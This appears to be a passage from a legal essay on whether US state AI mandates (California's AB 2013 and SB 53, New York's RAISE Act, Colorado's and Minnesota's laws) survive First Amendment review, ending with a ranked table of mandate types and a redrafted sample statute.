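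The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission. Under *Zauderer*, a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the rule is reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome. Courts apply the intermediate test from *Central Hudson* (1980) to commercial speech laws that fall outside *Zauderer*. Such a law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary.

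The Court narrowed *Zauderer* in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018). California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many run by opponents of abortion, to tell patients that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court voted five to four not to apply *Zauderer*'s lenient test, because the notice described the state's services instead of the clinics' own and because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". The majority added that it was not questioning health and safety warnings that courts had long accepted.

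*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is closer to the AI question. California had required social media companies to report how they handled categories of content the state had chosen, such as hate speech and misinformation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement. It suggested that a state could make a company disclose its terms of service and existing moderation policies, but California had gone further by making companies take positions on politically charged subjects.

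Scientific disputes can also make a mandate harder to defend. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's rule requiring shops to warn customers about carrying phones in their pockets, but Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts later struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. They suspect that judges are more comfortable with disclosures about how a product works than with ones implying that it is harmful. If so, safety laws are at a disadvantage because they require companies to discuss harm.

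### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

California's AB 2013 is the first AI disclosure law to face a serious court challenge. It requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data covering twelve topics, including the data's sources, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic data. xAI sued and asked for an injunction.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026. According to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he thought the law probably regulated commercial speech because it helps people choose between models. xAI argued that California's real aim was to change the opinions of xAI's models by exposing supposedly biased data. Bernal replied that the language about bias came from a labour federation that supported the bill, not from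 the statute or any legislator.

The judge said he might be inclined to find the summaries factual and uncontroversial, but he applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He found that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" under that test but had not shown that it was likely to win.

*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November. xAI wants strict scrutiny and argues that even a partial list of sources would help its rivals. California describes the training-data summaries as ordinary product information. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. The law remains in effect during the appeal.

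OpenAI has complied by grouping its data into broad sources, such as public material, partnerships and users. This disclosure helps California show that the burden is light, but xAI can argue that summaries this general do little for consumers and so do not directly advance a substantial interest.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to the largest developers of the most advanced models. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law) requires them to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework that describes how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and what they do to reduce that risk. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and the largest developers must send that office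 summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The incident reports and summaries are exempt from California's public records law, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), and the act protects employees who report dangers. Legislators removed an earlier draft's requirement for yearly independent audits starting in 2030.

SB 53 is more than a disclosure law because it requires developers to follow their own frameworks. A developer that doesn't can owe up to $1 million per violation, in a suit that only the attorney general may bring, under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law). If a company commits in its framework to using a classifier against weapons instructions, switching it off could be illegal, much as under clause 2 of the sample statute. But a court would find it hard to call that censorship by the state, because the company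 chose the classifier and may change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains why.

New York's RAISE Act similarly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble SB 53, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

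Both states had considered stronger rules. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature approved a comparable ban in June 2025, then dropped it in the amendments agreed with Hochul. Industry opposition explains these retreats at least as well as the First Amendment does. Bullock (2025) notes in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that every leading developer already writes and publishes safety protocols, which also made disclosure easier to accept.

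SB 53 is easier to defend than the law in *X Corp.* because it requires developers to describe their own approach. A company that thinks a risk is remote can set its thresholds accordingly. But a challenger could plausibly argue that catastrophic AI risk is itself controversial, since a leaked draft of a presidential order, quoted by Bullock, dismissed it as a "purely speculative suspicion". A challenger could also plausibly argue that a safety framework is not commercial speech, because a plan to prevent a pandemic mainly protects people who will never use the product, whereas a training-data summary informs customers.

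If the second argument succeeded, SB 53 would face strict scrutiny. The state would have a stronger justification than it has for AB 2013, since preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest. But the state would still have to explain why the public, and not just a regulator, needs to read the framework.

### The objection to altering "truthful outputs"

President Trump objected to state laws on different grounds in his executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He said, for example, that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. He told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that require models to "alter their truthful outputs", as well as disclosure laws that may violate the First Amendment. He also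 told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides such laws.

The order does not cancel any state law. Bullock explains that Congress can generally override state law but a president acting alone cannot. The law firm DWT says a policy statement from the commission would not override state law either. The administration can still sue states or try to withhold federal grants from them.

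Its theory is strong against a law that makes a chatbot say something false. A state that ordered models to tell borrowers that risky loans were safe would be both compelling speech and deceiving customers. But a filter that stops a model from explaining how to make sarin withholds true information without telling the user anything false. Deception is more likely when a model gives a vague answer and the user believes it is complete.

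Taken literally, the objection also counts more against the sample statute's weapons filter, category (a), than against its filter for "harmful misinformation." The weapons filter would suppress correct instructions for a nerve agent, which are a truthful output, while a working misinformation filter would suppress only falsehoods. Yet First Amendment law treats the weapons filter as much easier to justify.

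The administration took its objections to court in April 2026, when the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against the Colorado law. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, repeated the point about truthful output, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department also made a separate argument about equal treatment, attacking an exemption for AI systems used to increase diversity, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court decides whether to grant an injunction, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Constantin reports that the department later supported xAI against Minnesota's nudification ban, although the argument about truthful output fits fabricated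 nudes poorly.

Congress could override state AI laws, which the order cannot do. A bipartisan House draft would have overridden them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and the Senate draft that Stan describes would also override them. A state mandate could therefore satisfy the First Amendment and still become unenforceable.

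### From safest to weakest

The table assumes that model outputs are speech and that each law is carefully written. The results are predictions, since no appeals court has ruled on the merits of any of these mandates for AI.

| Mandate | Likely result | Main reason | Best counterargument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on a model's actions, such as breaking into computers | Survives | It restricts conduct, whatever the model writes about | Agents act by writing text, so a broad rule could restrict emails and posts |
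| Incident reports | Survives | They state facts about past events | A vague definition of "incident" could make companies judge which speech is harmful |
| Publishing a safety plan | Probably survives | The developer describes its own policy, and nobody loses access to an answer | Catastrophic risk is controversial, and the plan may not be commercial speech |
| Capability tests without a veto | Probably survives | No release waits for an official | Some tests force a company to express opinions about speech |
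| Liability after harm, with proof of fault | Often survives | A court acts only after an injury | Fear of damages can suppress lawful answers |
| Filters confined to unprotected speech | Could survive | Government may ban the material itself | A filter makes mistakes and cannot tell whether a person consented |
| Filters for weapons help | Uncertain | The danger is grave, but much of the information is lawful science | Criminal law comes too late to prevent a mass killing |
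| Approval before release | Probably fails | A refusal withholds every lawful answer too | Nobody can recall published weights |
| Filters for "harmful" or "false" speech | Fails | Most false statements are protected, and the standard is vague | Some lies, such as a wrong election date, do measurable harm |

If courts decided that AI outputs are not speech, filter mandates and approval rules would be much more likely to survive a constitutional challenge. Requirements for incident reports and safety plans would be no more likely to survive than before, because those documents are the company's own speech.

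Limits on actions come first because they usually raise no speech question, unless the action communicates something. A rule that an AI agent may not send emails without its user's approval would restrict speech, but it would apply to all emails regardless of their content, so a court would probably use intermediate scrutiny. A rule against sending "manipulative" emails would depend on their content, so it would belong near the bottom of the table.

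The incident reports SB 53 requires mostly concern events whose occurrence an expert can check, such as an injury caused by a loss of control over a model. But confidentiality does not make the reports immune from challenge, as the ruling against California's child-safety assessments showed.

DWT gives companies similar advice. It expects duties about process, such as testing and documentation, to be easier to defend than duties about what a model outputs. Tests are lower in the table than safety plans because the government chooses what to measure. A company that scores its model on an official test of "toxicity" has to adopt the state's terms, whereas it can describe its own policy in its own words.

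#### Why liability is not at the top

Courts often protect publishers from claims that they were merely careless, even though liability seems to be the traditional alternative to censorship. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate poisonous mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy, partly because it worried that liability would discourage publishers from offering ideas and information to the public.

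The same court accepted that a publisher might be liable for a faulty aeronautical chart, which it compared to a compass. A chatbot that writes an essay about foraging is like the encyclopedia, while one that identifies a mushroom from a photograph and labels it safe to eat is more like the chart. A law that required proof of recklessness, meaning that the developer consciously ignored a serious risk, would be more likely to survive than one based on ordinary negligence, because it would give developers less reason to block everything near a dangerous subject.

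#### Why filters are in the middle

A filter confined to unprotected speech should be easy to defend in theory, but the legislature has to describe the material in words that a program can apply. Minnesota's nudification ban shows how easily such a law can cover lawful images. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) makes that criticism even though Techdirt dislikes both nudification apps and Elon Musk, xAI's owner. The law passed the state Senate unanimously and received a single vote against it in the House, according to Bot Mutiny.

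xAI's own conduct helps both sides. MPR News carries a Reuters report that the company claims "rigorous protections" against sexualised images of real people and has begun suing users who get round them. Minnesota can argue from this that filters are feasible and cost xAI little lawful speech. xAI can reply that its voluntary measures and its lawsuits are a less restrictive way to reach the same goal.

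Filters that block help with weapons have a better justification, but their legal position is less certain because most people who ask about pathogens are entitled to an answer. They are still more likely to survive than approval rules because they leave the rest of the model available, and a court can correct them by narrowing the category of blocked outputs.

### The sample statute, redrafted

The sample statute could keep all four clauses in a form that courts are more likely to accept. Category (c), "harmful misinformation", would have to go. The new version might read:

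1. A large developer must publish a plan for preventing its models from giving serious help with biological or chemical weapons, and must follow it. The developer chooses the methods.
2. The developer must run an output classifier that blocks workable production methods for those weapons, except for users whose research needs it has verified. It must also block realistic sexual images of an identifiable real person who has not confirmed consent. The developer must tell users when it has blocked an answer and offer prompt review by its staff.
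3. The developer must test each new model for weapons help and for the ability to break into computers, and must send the results to an agency in confidence before release. No approval is necessary. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, it must wait 30 days, during which the agency may ask a judge to forbid publication.
4. The developer must pay damages, following a trial, if it recklessly allowed its model to produce content covered by clause 2 and that content caused injury.

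A final provision would state that if a court strikes down one clause, the others remain in force. The weapons filter in clause 2 is the most vulnerable clause, and it would be safer in a federal statute than in a state one.

Each change gives up some safety. Clause 1 no longer requires refusal training, so a developer can comply with a weak plan. Penalizing companies for breaking their plans may also encourage them to promise little. A legislature could set minimum standards, but the more precisely officials specified which answers a model must refuse, the more the clause would resemble the original version.

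The narrower weapons category in clause 2 lets through general explanations that a skilled attacker might combine. The exception for researchers is also a risk. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks, and someone with his credentials would probably pass the check. Telling users about each block addresses the worry that filters silently distort truthful answers, but it also helps attackers learn which wording triggers the classifier.

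The consent rule for images fixes a fault in Minnesota's law by letting an adult use the technology on her own photograph. But it gives victims less protection, because an abuser can forge their consent. The classifier may also fail to recognise a private person whom the user describes without a name or photograph. A list of images already found unlawful would be safer in court, but nearly useless here, since a generator makes a new image each time.

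Clause 3 gives up the most. If a model will run only on the developer's computers, the company may release it the same day the agency receives alarming results, and thousands of people could use it before a judge hears the case. The redraft allows that risk because the developer can still fix or withdraw the model. It keeps a waiting period only for published weights. Even with that wait, the agency might need more than 30 days to prove its case, and the developer may publish the weights if the judge is not persuaded in time.

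The recklessness requirement in clause 4 leaves people injured by an ordinary careless mistake without a claim under the statute, and it makes every other claim harder to prove. A victim would need internal records showing that the company knew of the danger. The test results under clause 3 could sometimes provide that evidence. After an attack that killed thousands, the damages from even a successful claim might exceed the developer's assets.

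Removing category (c) leaves users exposed to false medical advice and invented quotations. A legislature could restore a little of the lost protection by separately banning knowingly giving voters the wrong date or place for an election. The ban would not apply to a chatbot that gave the wrong date by mistake, which is the more common problem.
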